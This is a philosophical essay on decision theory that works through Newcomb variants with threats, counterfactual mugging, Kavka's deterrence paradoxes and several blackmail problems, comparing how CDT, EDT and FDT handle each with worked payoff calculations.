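If an agent should do what she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to do, we need to specify how much earlier. In the hitchhiker's case, the natural answer is before the driver made up his mind. Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't go back further. As a child she may have belonged to a religion she has since rejected, and she would have committed herself to its rules. She also knew less then, so it isn't obvious that she should follow the plans she would have made.

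Often there was no suitable moment. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor makes an offer that depends on a distant digit of pi, before he knows what the digit is. If it turns out to be even, he will give the agent $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $1,000 had it been odd. If it is odd, he will ask her for the $1,000. It is odd, and he asks. For someone who thought odd and even equally likely, the policy of paying would be worth:

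0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

But the agent may have looked up the digit years before she heard of the offer. To recommend paying, an updateless theory then has to rely on what she would have chosen if she had known about the offer but not the digit, a state she was never in. Carlsmith knows of no principled way to decide which facts she should imagine forgetting.

The same difficulty affects situations the agent has never considered. Nobody can plan for every possible case, and these theories don't require it. When a case arises, the agent can work out what the best policy would have been, and a good predictor can anticipate her reasoning. But her answer depends on which effects of the policy she includes. The hitchhiker's best policy is to pay when judged from the desert, but Carlsmith suggests that when judged from some years earlier, it might be to refuse every ride, so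 that her younger self would be less tempted by ill-advised trips into the desert.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes that the agent choose her commitments from the standpoint of the present. She would set aside some time to think through hypothetical problems, decide which commitments she wants and make them at once. Those commitments would then reflect her current knowledge and values rather than those of her childhood. But a commitment made today cannot influence a scan from last week, a drawback that affects any follower of CDT who reforms. An earlier standpoint covers more forecasts, but the agent knew less then about the situations she would face.

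## A threat that arrives after the forecast

The following constructed example adds a threat to Newcomb's problem to see whether a predictor can forecast a change of mind that comes from outside the agent. The predictor has filled the boxes and left, and the agent is about to take only the opaque box. A stranger then walks in and threatens to harm her unless she takes both boxes. She is sure that he means it, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid the harm.

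The predictor could have foreseen the threat's effect, but only if it knew both how she responds to threats and that this one was coming. If it knew both, and she is someone who gives in, it expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. If it knew only that she planned to take just the opaque box, it put the million in.

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
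| She yields and takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| She refuses and takes one box | $950,000 | −$50,000 |

Yielding leaves her $51,000 better off whatever the box contains, because she gains $1,000 and avoids the $50,000 harm. But if the predictor foresaw the threat, people who yield mostly find the box empty.

### What the forecast takes into account

Some predictors forecast only what the agent would do if nobody interfered. Such a predictor fills the box whether or not she would give in to a threat. An intention reader also fills it, because when it examined her she intended to take one box and expected no threat.

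An act forecaster has to predict whether the stranger will come. A policy forecaster predicts what she would do with the threat and what she would do without it. If she would yield to the threat, those two predictions differ, and the predictor needs a rule for whether to fill the box. It could act on the prediction for whichever situation it considers more likely, or fill the box only if she would take one box in both situations.

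The agent cannot tell from a good track record which of these predictors she is facing. Suppose strangers threaten one player in a thousand, and every threatened player had planned to take one box but gives in. A predictor that ignores threats will be wrong about all of these players, but if it is right about everyone else, it will still be right 99.9% of the time.

Neal requires that nothing the agent in Newcomb's problem knows while deliberating affect how likely she thinks the forecast is to be correct, given her choice. In his example of how this can fail, players choose at random, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a player in the first group can work out that the predictor expected one box, so she can be certain that the forecast is right if she takes one box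 and wrong if she takes two. A threatened agent is in the same position if she knows that her predictor ignores threats.

Neal also discusses a game-show contestant who is a philosophy student and former military intelligence officer. The predictor might be right about 99% of philosophy students but bad at predicting former intelligence officers, so she cannot assume that the 99% applies to her. Neal thinks such doubts are harder to sustain when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, because hardly anyone is an exception. A threatened player has better grounds for doubt, since she knows what makes her case unusual.

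### Knowing the agent and knowing her surroundings

Whether a predictor can foresee the stranger depends on how much of the world it knows. The commenter on *How to formalize predictors* who distinguished a mind reader from Laplace's demon added a third, more powerful predictor, a demiurge that has already watched the whole history of the universe and is now replaying it. The demiurge would know about the stranger, but the mind reader wouldn't unless the agent was expecting him. The commenter's demon works from local conditions, such as the air currents around a tossed coin, so it might miss a stranger who was still in another city when it made its forecast.

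A detailed simulation does not avoid the difficulty. Neal points out that a predictor that simulates someone's thoughts must also simulate her physical environment, perhaps including the coins she tosses. The simulation must also include anyone who might walk in. A simulation of the agent alone in a room could reproduce every thought she would have there and still wrongly predict what she does when a stranger threatens her.

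Simulation also complicates CDT's advice because, as Neal argues, an agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If she knows that the predictor left the stranger out of its simulation, she can infer from the threat that she is the real participant, and under CDT she should yield. If the predictor included him, she cannot tell which she is. Under CDT, she should then refuse if she cares about the real participant's winnings and thinks there is more than roughly a 5% chance that she is the simulation.

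Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers an oracle whose beliefs about the future are caused by future events, much as our memories are caused by past ones. Such an oracle would not need to know anything about the stranger in advance. If it filled the boxes, it could see the agent taking both without having to work out why, and her act would be a cause of what is in the box. CDT would then tell her to refuse, since she would get $950,000 by refusing and only $1,000 by yielding. Neal excludes such oracles from Newcomb's problem, and Nozick set aside influence backwards in time in his original paper. An ordinary predictor has to rely on what it can find out before the choice, so it can be wrong about the stranger even if it is right about the agent.

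### What yielding is worth

Let s be the probability that the forecast included the threat and its effect on an agent who yields. Suppose also that the predictor always recognises people who will take one box even under threat. Once the threat has come, the two responses are worth:

Yield = s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − s × $1,000,000

Refuse = $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $950,000

Refusing is better when s is above 0.051. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the predictor allowed for the threat, yielding is worth $901,000, which is $49,000 less than refusing.

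Leaving aside simulations and oracles, CDT still recommends yielding at every value of s, because yielding leaves the agent $51,000 better off whether the box is full or empty. This advice matters to a follower of CDT who has committed herself to one-boxing in a way that doesn't cover threats, since without any commitment she would have taken both boxes even if no one had threatened her.

EDT and FDT both follow the threshold, but for different reasons. Under EDT, refusing is good evidence that the box is full, while yielding leaves a probability s that it is empty. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares treat each observation as a separate input to the agent's decision procedure. After hearing the threat, the agent asks what would happen if her procedure answered "both boxes" to the input "threatened". If the predictor worked out her answer to that input, she has to imagine a different forecast.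 If it worked out only what she would do without a threat, the forecast stays the same and she loses nothing by yielding. Under FDT, s is therefore the probability that the predictor considered what she would do if threatened.

EDT and FDT can disagree about s. Suppose people who give in to threats are often people who would have taken both boxes anyway. Yielding is then some evidence that the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes, even if the predictor ignored the threat. EDT counts this evidence unless the agent already knows that she would have taken one box without the threat. FDT does not count it, because her response to the threat had no effect on what the predictor calculated.

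The threshold also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is worth H dollars to the agent, refusing is better when:

s > (H + $1,000) / $1,000,000

| Harm threatened | Refuse if s is above |
|---|---|
| $500 | 0.0015 |
| $50,000 | 0.051 |
| $500,000 | 0.501 |
| $999,000 or more | Never |

An agent should yield to a large enough threat, even if the predictor was certain to foresee this and yielding means losing the million. The threat is large enough if the harm would be worse than losing $999,000.

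### Choosing before a threat appears

Most players will never meet the stranger. Suppose that he threatens one player in ten, chosen without regard to the forecast, and that everyone takes one box unless threatened. If the predictor foresees every threat, so that s = 1, the averages are:

Yielders = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Refusers = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $950,000 = $995,000

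If the predictor foresees no threats (s = 0), yielders average $1,000,100 and refusers still average $995,000, so being willing to yield gains $5,100 on average. If the predictor foresees threats (s = 1), being willing to yield costs $94,900 on average. A follower of CDT who thought that s was 1 and could commit herself before the forecast would pay up to $94,900 to extend her commitment to taking one box so that it also covered threats.

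The predictor can also penalise yielders without knowing who will be threatened. If it samples a player's choice, as in *How to formalize predictors*, it could run a trial in which a threat appears with probability 0.1, and fill the box only if the player takes one box in the trial. A yielder then finds the box empty one time in ten, whether or not the real stranger comes, so some yielders now lose the million without being threatened. A yielder's average is again $900,100, because it depends only on how often the box is full and how often she takes the extra $1,000.

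| How the predictor decides | Average for yielders | Average for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores threats | $1,000,100 | $995,000 |
| It foresees each threat and its effect | $900,100 | $995,000 |
| It runs a trial with a 10% chance of a threat | $900,100 | $995,000 |
| It fills the box only if she would take one box in both situations | $100 | $995,000 |

Under the strict rule in the last row, yielders always face an empty box. The nine in ten who receive no threat take only that box and get nothing, while the threatened ones take both and get $1,000. Yielders do much worse with this predictor than with one that knows exactly when the stranger will come, even though this predictor may know nothing about his movements. The agent's loss therefore depends on the rule for filling the box as well as on what the predictor knows.

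False alarms can also put refusers ahead. Suppose an act forecaster misses every real threat but wrongly expects one in 1% of the games where none comes. Yielders then lose another 0.9 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $9,000 on average, which brings them down to $991,100, below the refusers' average.

### Why yielding need not be inconsistent

Someone who planned to take one box and then takes both under threat has changed her decision, but not necessarily her policy. "Take one box" doesn't specify what she will do if someone threatens her. Her full policy might be to take one box unless the threatened harm is above some limit, and the formula for H gives that limit. If s is 0.02, for example, she should refuse when the harm is worth less than $19,000 and yield when it is worth more. When the stranger threatens harm worth $50,000, she yields, as she would have wanted to before the forecast.

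The threat gives the agent a new incentive, which is an ordinary reason to decide differently. If she had never thought about threats, she has no earlier preference about them to reverse. As with the shopkeeper who stays closed on Sunday, she is dynamically inconsistent only if she had already considered this specific threat and preferred to refuse.

A follower of CDT can fit that description when s is high. If s is 0.9, then before the forecast she would commit herself to refusing, but if she has made no commitment, she yields after the forecast. Her defence is the one causalists give in the original problem, that the early and late decisions have different effects. The threat gives someone who rejects that defence no new reason to accept it, although it raises the immediate cost of taking one box from $1,000 to $51,000.

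Giving in to a threat also need not show that the agent had a bad decision rule. Yudkowsky considers a version of the alphabetical-order case where the agent's species is at stake, and says he would think less of any rule that kept the agent from giving way. His case is about how the agent thinks rather than how many boxes she takes, but the same seems true of threats when the harm is large enough.

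Someone who consistently yields to threats can still lose the million. A predictor who knows her policy can forecast her response more easily than that of someone who would agonise over the threat. She may accept this loss in advance because the threatened harm would be worse. But she can't reasonably expect a predictor who knew she would take both boxes to treat her as a one-boxer.

### When the threat depends on the forecast

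So far, the stranger has not known what the predictor expected. Suppose instead that an informant tells him, and that he decides whether to threaten the agent accordingly. The forecast can now change the behaviour it is about, even though the agent never sees it. (A predictor that makes the threat itself has further reasons to care how she will respond.)

A forecast is consistent if it is still true after everything it causes has happened. No forecast is consistent if the stranger threatens the agent only when the predictor expects her to take one box, and she would yield by taking both. If the predictor forecasts one box, the stranger threatens her and she takes both. If it forecasts two, there is no threat and she takes one.

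Now suppose that he threatens her only if the predictor has forecast two boxes. Either forecast is then self-fulfilling. If the predictor forecasts one box, he leaves her alone and she takes one. If it forecasts two, he threatens her and she takes both.

| When the stranger threatens her | Her response to a threat | If the predictor forecasts one box | If the predictor forecasts two boxes | Consistent forecasts |
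|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a forecast of one box | Yield | She takes both | She takes one | None |
| Only after a forecast of one box | Refuse | She takes one | She takes one | One box |
| Only after a forecast of two boxes | Yield | She takes one | She takes both | One box and two boxes |
| Only after a forecast of two boxes | Refuse | She takes one | She takes one | One box |

An agent who refuses to yield takes one box whatever the stranger does, so "one box" is the only consistent forecast for her. But the predictor has to know that she would refuse. If it wrongly thinks that she would yield, it may find no consistent forecast, or find two and pick the wrong one.

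Neal notes that the same thing can happen without a threat when both boxes are transparent. No forecast is correct for someone who takes only one box when she sees that one is empty, but takes both when she sees the million. Either forecast is correct for someone who does the reverse. In both kinds of problem, the forecast affects what the agent encounters before she chooses: what she sees in the transparent boxes, or whether she meets the stranger in the informant problem.

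When no forecast is consistent, the value of yielding depends on what the predictor does about it. If it fills the box anyway, the stranger comes and the yielder gets $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty, nobody comes, and she takes one empty box. Let g be the probability that it fills the box:

Yield = g × $1,001,000

Refuse = $950,000

Yielding is better only if g is above about 0.949. A predictor that tossed a coin would leave yielders with an average of $500,500.

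The predictor might try to avoid this problem by forecasting a probability instead of a single choice. If it fills the box with probability g, a yielder takes one box with probability 1 − g, so the two probabilities match only when g is one half. Over many games, a forecast of "50% likely to take one box" would then be exactly right. But she would still take both boxes whenever the predictor had filled the box and one whenever it had left the box empty, so its decision about the box would be wrong in every game.

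When two forecasts are consistent, the predictor can leave either amount in the box and still be right. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a powerful predictor that tells an agent its forecast can control her by choosing among the consistent possibilities. Here the stranger's behaviour gives the predictor similar power, even though the predictor tells her nothing. A predictor that wants to keep its money can forecast two boxes for every yielder, pay each of them only $1,000, and never make a mistake. If it chooses "two boxes" half the time, yielders average $500,500, while refusers get $1,000,000.

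Refusing is riskier if the predictor can be wrong about refusers. Suppose that it wrongly forecasts two boxes for 1% of them. The stranger then threatens those people, and they take one empty box and suffer the harm. Refusers average:

0.99 × $1,000,000 − 0.01 × $50,000 = $989,500

Yielders do better than that only if the predictor selects "two boxes" for them less than about 1.05% of the time.

The agent can also learn from the threat what is in the box, if she knows how the stranger decides whether to come. If he comes only after a forecast of one box, his arrival shows that the million is there. EDT then recommends yielding, just as it recommends taking both boxes when they are transparent. If he comes only after a forecast of two, his arrival shows that the box is empty, so refusing cannot protect the million. CDT and EDT both recommend yielding. FDT recommends refusing if the policy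 of refusing does well enough overall, which makes this case a milder version of MacAskill's bomb. A refuser who meets the stranger loses $51,000 compared with yielding, for the sake of a policy that usually keeps him away.

### What a perfect predictor requires

Writers often treat a perfect predictor as the extreme case of a very good one. The online post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* says that we can make the predictor as accurate as we like without changing the nature of the problem. This is reasonable in the standard problem, because nothing the agent encounters before choosing depends on the forecast. But once the stranger has an informant, greater accuracy may be impossible. Suppose he threatens the agent whenever the forecast is one box and never when it is two. If she yields to threats, every forecast will be wrong, however much the predictor knows about her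 brain.

The stranger can also limit a predictor's accuracy without reducing it to zero. Suppose he reaches her after only 10% of forecasts of one box. Forecasting one box is then right 90% of the time, while forecasting two is always wrong, because he stays away and she takes one. A predictor can therefore be right at most 90% of the time, even if it foresees perfectly whether he would reach her, because neither forecast is correct on the occasions when he would.

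In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that Newcomb's problem already contains a conflict over who controls what. On one reading, the predictor sets how its forecast depends on the agent's choice, and the agent sets how often she takes each option. On the other, the agent chooses independently of the forecast, and the predictor sets only how often it makes each forecast. They prove that the two readings cannot both hold in full. For instance, if the agent takes both boxes three times in four regardless of the forecast, the predictor cannot be right every time. They call perfect prediction a "red herring" because the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

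Neal objects that treating the forecast and choice as independent discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has some skill. That seems a good objection to their claim to have resolved the original paradox, but their point about control still applies to the stranger with an informant. He and the agent together determine how her choice depends on the forecast. If he threatens her only after a forecast of one box and she yields, they have ensured that the forecast will be wrong, and the predictor cannot also stipulate that it will be right.

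Assuming a perfect predictor therefore also means assuming something about the agent and the stranger. If the stranger threatens the agent when the forecast is one box, she must be someone who would refuse him or who would not take one box when left alone. An agent who always takes both boxes is also perfectly predictable, since the stranger never has a reason to threaten her, but she leaves with $1,000. An agent who refuses the threat leaves with $950,000 after suffering the harm.

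## Threats made because they are predicted to work

The stranger in the last example was sure to carry out his threat, but many threats are harder to believe. A threatener wants the target to comply, and once she has refused, harming her usually leaves him worse off. If she realises this, she can predict that he will change his mind and back down, so the target is now the predictor.

### What makes a threat believable

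*The Blackmail Equation*, an online forum post based on a model of Yudkowsky's, describes a baron who demands money from a countess for keeping quiet about their affair. Exposure would hurt him as much as her. The first number in each cell is his payoff and the second is hers:

| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

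The baron loses 100 if he reveals the affair, whatever the countess does. If she refuses and he then does what is best for him, he stays silent. A countess who foresees this refuses and loses nothing. Game theorists call such a threat "not credible" because the threatener would not want to carry it out when the time came.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. The baron's blackmail can be part of one. If he plans to reveal the affair unless she pays, her best reply is to pay, and because she pays, he never has to carry out the threat. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, now known as subgame perfection. Each player's strategy must be the best one from every point the game could reach, even points that the players' strategies avoid. The baron's plan fails this test at the point where she has refused, since silence would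 then be worth 0 to him and revealing −100. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, she refuses and he stays silent. The countess predicts what the baron would choose after a refusal, just as a sophisticated chooser predicts his own later choices.

She doesn't need to be certain that he will back down. If he would reveal the affair with probability c, she loses 100c on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she should refuse whenever c is below 10%. This holds under both CDT and EDT.

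The result changes if the baron can fix his response in advance and the countess knows that he has. He can choose among four tactics:

| The baron's tactic | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | 10 | −10 |

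He does best with the last tactic, blackmail. Because she pays, he never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter how much revealing would hurt him. The post remarks that he could add a promise to burn down his own palace. This assumes that she treats his tactic as a fact she cannot influence. If she could fix her own response first, they would be competing over who commits first, which is a separate problem.

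The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that someone trying to deter another person may benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information (summarised in Kavka 1978, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*). The countess would have more reason to pay if the baron was spiteful enough to ruin himself to hurt her, had left a sealed letter with a newspaper and could not get it back, or had not realised that the scandal would ruin him too, because in each case he would not back down.

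### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

A threatener who has no such device and cannot bluff must really intend to carry out the threat. Kavka's main example is a nation that believes it can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It fears that its rival would learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage, so the rival can in effect read its intentions. But retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation recognises that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack came.

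Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation, which he defines by four conditions. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. The intention would very likely prevent it. The threatened harm is very large, but not much larger than the harm of the offence. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

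In such a situation, Kavka argues, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Suppose that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100, and that the intention reduces the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%. The expected harm is then:

Without the intention = 0.5 × 100 = 50

With the intention = 0.05 × 200 = 10

Kavka assumes that the act with the best expected consequences is right when it would prevent a catastrophe involving serious injustice, at a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He does not assume that this holds in every case.

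Kavka's conclusion contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, and it applies to conditional intentions too. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is hardly better if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that we usually judge an intention by the act it leads to because it has few other important effects, whereas a deterrent intention also influences the other side. He also calls such intentions self-stultifying, because if they succeed, the occasion for carrying them out never arises.

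In a further paradox, Kavka argues that a rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. The moral reasons against retaliating are conclusive, so a defender who is disposed to retaliate either does not treat them as conclusive for her, and is not morally good, or does treat them as conclusive, and is not rational. She might make a determined pledge to retaliate, and some unusual people may be able to give themselves the disposition this way. But Kavka denies that the resulting intention would be rational because, as in his later toxin puzzle, her reasons are for having the intention and not for the act.

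A defender who foresees that she would change her mind if attacked does not intend to retaliate, however unlikely the attack is. The deterrent intention may still look easier to form than the intention to drink the toxin, because the defender never has to act if deterrence works, while the person who wins the million still faces the toxin the next day.

Kavka thought few actual situations are Special Deterrent Situations, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. His paradoxes therefore matter less in practice, but they remain. Bluffing is promising only because most targets cannot forecast well what the threatener would do.

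### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

Gauthier argued in 1984 that if a threatener intended to carry out a threat and the target ignored it, carrying it out can be rational. He held that if adopting the deterrent policy was rational, nobody can consistently accept the policy and reject the acts it requires.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but rejected this step. He sided with Kavka, arguing that forming the intention and retaliating are two acts at two times, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Lewis acknowledged the unhappy result that the act someone should perform might cause her to perform one she should not.

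Lewis also considered an argument in Gauthier's favour. To form an intention to retaliate, the threatener has to do more than say "I shall". He has to give himself something that would move him to act, presumably a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy that desire, and so seems rational after all. Lewis replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one implanted desire that conflicts with everything else the threatener wants.

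Lewis thought it harder to judge the threatener himself. The officers who stand ready to launch a retaliatory strike would be protecting their country in the best way possible, but would also be prepared to commit a useless massacre. He saw no need to combine these judgements into a single verdict. He also thought the philosophical case had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States practised, and called the comparison "completely bogus".

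Brams and Kilgour objected to Gauthier's calculation on different grounds. They thought it made sense only if an earlier commitment ensured that the threatener would carry out his threats. With such a commitment, the threatener has no decision left to make after the target refuses. Gauthier made the stronger claim that a threatener who still has a choice should retaliate.

Gauthier had given up this claim by 1994, but he still defended keeping assurances. The test he proposed for assurances explains the difference. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help is better off than if he had never offered to, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it, because the threat gained him nothing and carrying it out harms him. Under the revised theory, a rational agent should therefore back down if his threat fails. If he knows this in advance, he cannot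 sincerely make the threat.

Lewis's view does not help this threatener much either. Lewis shows that one can consistently approve of forming the intention to retaliate while condemning the retaliation. But a threatener who accepts both judgements and expects to act on them expects not to retaliate. He can deter an accurate forecaster only by becoming someone who would retaliate.

### What it is worth to refuse

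A blackmailer can avoid the problem by making it impossible to back down. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called Mechanical Blackmail, in which the blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the target. He writes a program that will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target pays him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it.

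Once a threatener has committed himself, his target no longer has any reason to expect him to back down, but he now has a strong reason to forecast what she will do, because he suffers along with her if she refuses. The baron, for example, gains 10 if the countess pays and loses 100 if she refuses, so making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance that she will pay is above 10/11.

This gives the target a way to protect herself. Suppose that a blackmailer threatens only the people he forecasts will pay, and that he always carries out a threat if someone refuses. He demands $1,000, and exposure would cost the target $10,000. His forecast is right with probability a, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. Refusers lose money only when he mistakes them for payers, and payers lose money whenever he recognises them:

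Average loss from refusing = (1 − a) × $10,000

Average loss from paying = a × $1,000

Refusing is the better policy once a is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Refusers lose on average | Payers lose on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 0.8 | $2,000 | $800 |
| 10/11 | $909 | $909 |
| 0.95 | $500 | $950 |
| 0.99 | $100 | $990 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 |

More generally, if he demands D and exposure costs H, refusing is better when a is above H / (H + D). For the hitchhiker, paying was worthwhile even if the driver's predictions were little better than a coin toss, because the ride was worth so much more than the fare. Here refusers risk losing the large sum, so the forecast has to be much more accurate before refusing is worth it.

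The blackmailer's overall accuracy matters less than how much more often he threatens payers than refusers. Refusing a threat costs ten times as much as paying, so refusing is the better policy if he threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as payers. If he threatens 1% of payers and 0.05% of refusers, for example, payers lose $10 on average and refusers lose $5, even though he leaves almost everyone in both groups alone.

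### Once the threat has arrived

An agent who follows CDT pays when the threat arrives, because she loses $1,000 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses. An agent who follows EDT also pays. Before the threat, learning that she would refuse would have been good news, since the blackmailer mostly leaves people who refuse alone, but now she knows that he has threatened her. If his forecasts are right 99% of the time, followers of both theories would beforehand have paid up to $890 for a device that made them refuse.

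FDT recommends refusing if the forecast is accurate enough, because the agent compares the average loss from a policy of refusing with that from a policy of giving in, even after she receives the threatening letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that she does not refuse at any price. In Mechanical Blackmail, suppose that the blackmailer always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens refusers with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that payers lose, so she refuses. The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that she pays. (They give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but refusing would cost only $110 on average at that rate. They presumably meant 0.11%, which makes it $1,100.)

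Adopting a policy of refusing may not give a follower of CDT the same protection. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, points out that she could drop the policy once she was blackmailed, and would then be better off doing so. A blackmailer who foresees this will threaten her anyway.

Pruss suggests giving the agent the power to make outcomes worse for herself, but not better. She makes a commitment by lowering the value to her of every outcome in which she breaks it. She might make a serious promise, or build a robot that will give her a painful shock if she breaks the commitment. Suppose she attaches a penalty worth $9,500 to paying a blackmailer. If a blackmailer then demands $1,000, paying costs her $10,500 in total and refusing costs $10,000, so even under CDT she refuses.

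She would like to cancel the penalty when the threat arrives, but she can only add penalties. She could get herself to pay by making refusal even worse, but paying would still cost $10,500, so she has no reason to, and the policy is stable. Real people's penalties are often less stable, because people forgive themselves for broken promises. A penalty will not deter a blackmailer who expects the target to forgive herself.

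Schwarz's remedy for the hitchhiker, changing what the agent wants, also works against blackmail. Someone with a strong sense of pride might rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit. If so, refusing is the rational choice under CDT, and blackmailers who know this about her leave her alone. Her pride is close to the implanted desire that Lewis considered, except that it need not conflict with everything else she wants.

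### XOR blackmail

EDT has a further weakness that CDT and FDT do not share. Soares and Fallenstein described it in 2015 in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares later analysed. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

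- She has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she would not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and the predictor never makes a mistake. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two things being true. Suppose she receives the letter and the chance of termites was 10%.

| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average loss |
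|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses $0 | $100,000 |

Under EDT, she pays. Given that the letter has arrived, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she does, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. But payers have termites just as often as refusers. Her policy only determines whether the letter comes when she has termites or when she doesn't, and payers lose an extra $900 on average.

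A common defence of EDT in other problems is that an agent who knows her own inclinations well learns nothing more from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this does not help here because, even if she already knows she will pay, she still associates refusing with having termites.

Before any letter arrives, she would pay up to $900 to make sure she refuses, because committing to refuse gives her no evidence about termites. The same reversal occurs in Newcomb's Soda, and updateless EDT avoids it.

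CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they differ on what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose she gets the letter, refuses and finds termites. A follower of CDT thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would also have lost $1,000. This means imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. A follower of FDT thinks that if she were someone who paid, she would still have had the termites but would not have received the letter.

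XOR blackmail isn't a threat in the usual sense, because the predictor does not offer to do or prevent anything. People who pay him get only good news, and they would have been just as well off without it. An ordinary blackmailer controls whether the harm occurs, so paying him can make sense even under CDT.

### Threateners whom a refusal does not deter

A policy of refusing works only if it makes threats less likely. Suppose that some blackmailers ignore forecasts and threaten everybody, while the rest are right 99% of the time. If u is the share who ignore forecasts, the average losses become:

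Refuse = u × $10,000 + (1 − u) × $100

Pay = u × $1,000 + (1 − u) × $990

Refusing is better only if u is below about 9%. If u is 5%, refusers lose $595 on average and payers lose about $990. If u is 20%, refusers lose $2,080 on average and payers lose $992.

A refuser who receives a threat can also infer that it probably came from someone her policy could not deter. If u, the share of blackmailers who ignore forecasts, is 5%, about 84% of the threats she receives come from them. She should still refuse under FDT if she cannot tell them apart from blackmailers who heed forecasts, because a policy of paying would invite threats from the other 95%.

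If the countess can tell which blackmailers ignore forecasts, she does better by paying them and refusing the rest. But this gives blackmailers a reason to ignore forecasts, or pretend to. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposes that she give in only to blackmailers who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, unless they became that way to exploit this exception. The proposal makes sense in principle, but it requires her to know both that a blackmailer ignores forecasts and how he came to do so.

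Even a blackmailer who tries to threaten only people who would pay will sometimes threaten a refuser by mistake. Schwarz uses such a case to argue against FDT. The blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, and he demands one dollar to keep quiet about something that would ruin the target. The target is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks that she should obviously pay.

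A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz agreed that it sometimes does, but said it still recommends refusing some highly reliable blackmailers. The formula above supports him. If exposure would cost $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy once accuracy exceeds 100,000 / 100,001, or about 99.999%. If the blackmailer is wrong once in a million cases, refusers lose 10 cents on average and payers lose almost exactly $1. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even though a person threatened by mistake then loses $100,000 to save $1.

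### Replies to Schwarz

Defenders of FDT can reply, as they do about MacAskill's Bomb case, that this person had a good policy and was very unlucky. The two sides still disagree about whether to assess the policy or the act.

An online reply to Schwarz that doesn't rely on averages argues that he wrongly assumes the person facing the threat is real. The blackmailer has to work out how she would respond before he decides whether to threaten her, so the description of her situation also fits the hypothetical version of her he considers. If she refuses, she is probably only this hypothetical version, and the real one never receives a threat.

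Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer has only thought about how his victim would respond. If he runs a detailed enough simulation of her, Neal's point about simulated participants in Newcomb's problem applies, and she may have a causal reason to refuse. But most blackmailers who judge a victim's character do not create a conscious copy of her.

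It is more useful to compare the target with the threatener, because a policy of refusing is also a deterrent intention. The target intends to accept a large loss if someone threatens her, so that nobody will. Her intention has the structure Kavka described, though without the harm to innocent people. It also has the same weakness, because once deterrence has failed, carrying out the intention costs her $9,000 more than abandoning it.

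It is therefore hard to judge the target and the threatener by different standards. If Lewis is right that a failed threat isn't worth carrying out, there is a parallel reason to agree with Schwarz that the target should pay. Anyone who thinks the target should refuse because her policy was a good one has to take seriously a blackmailer who defends carrying out his threats in the same way. His policy may be morally worse, but that doesn't make it less instrumentally rational.

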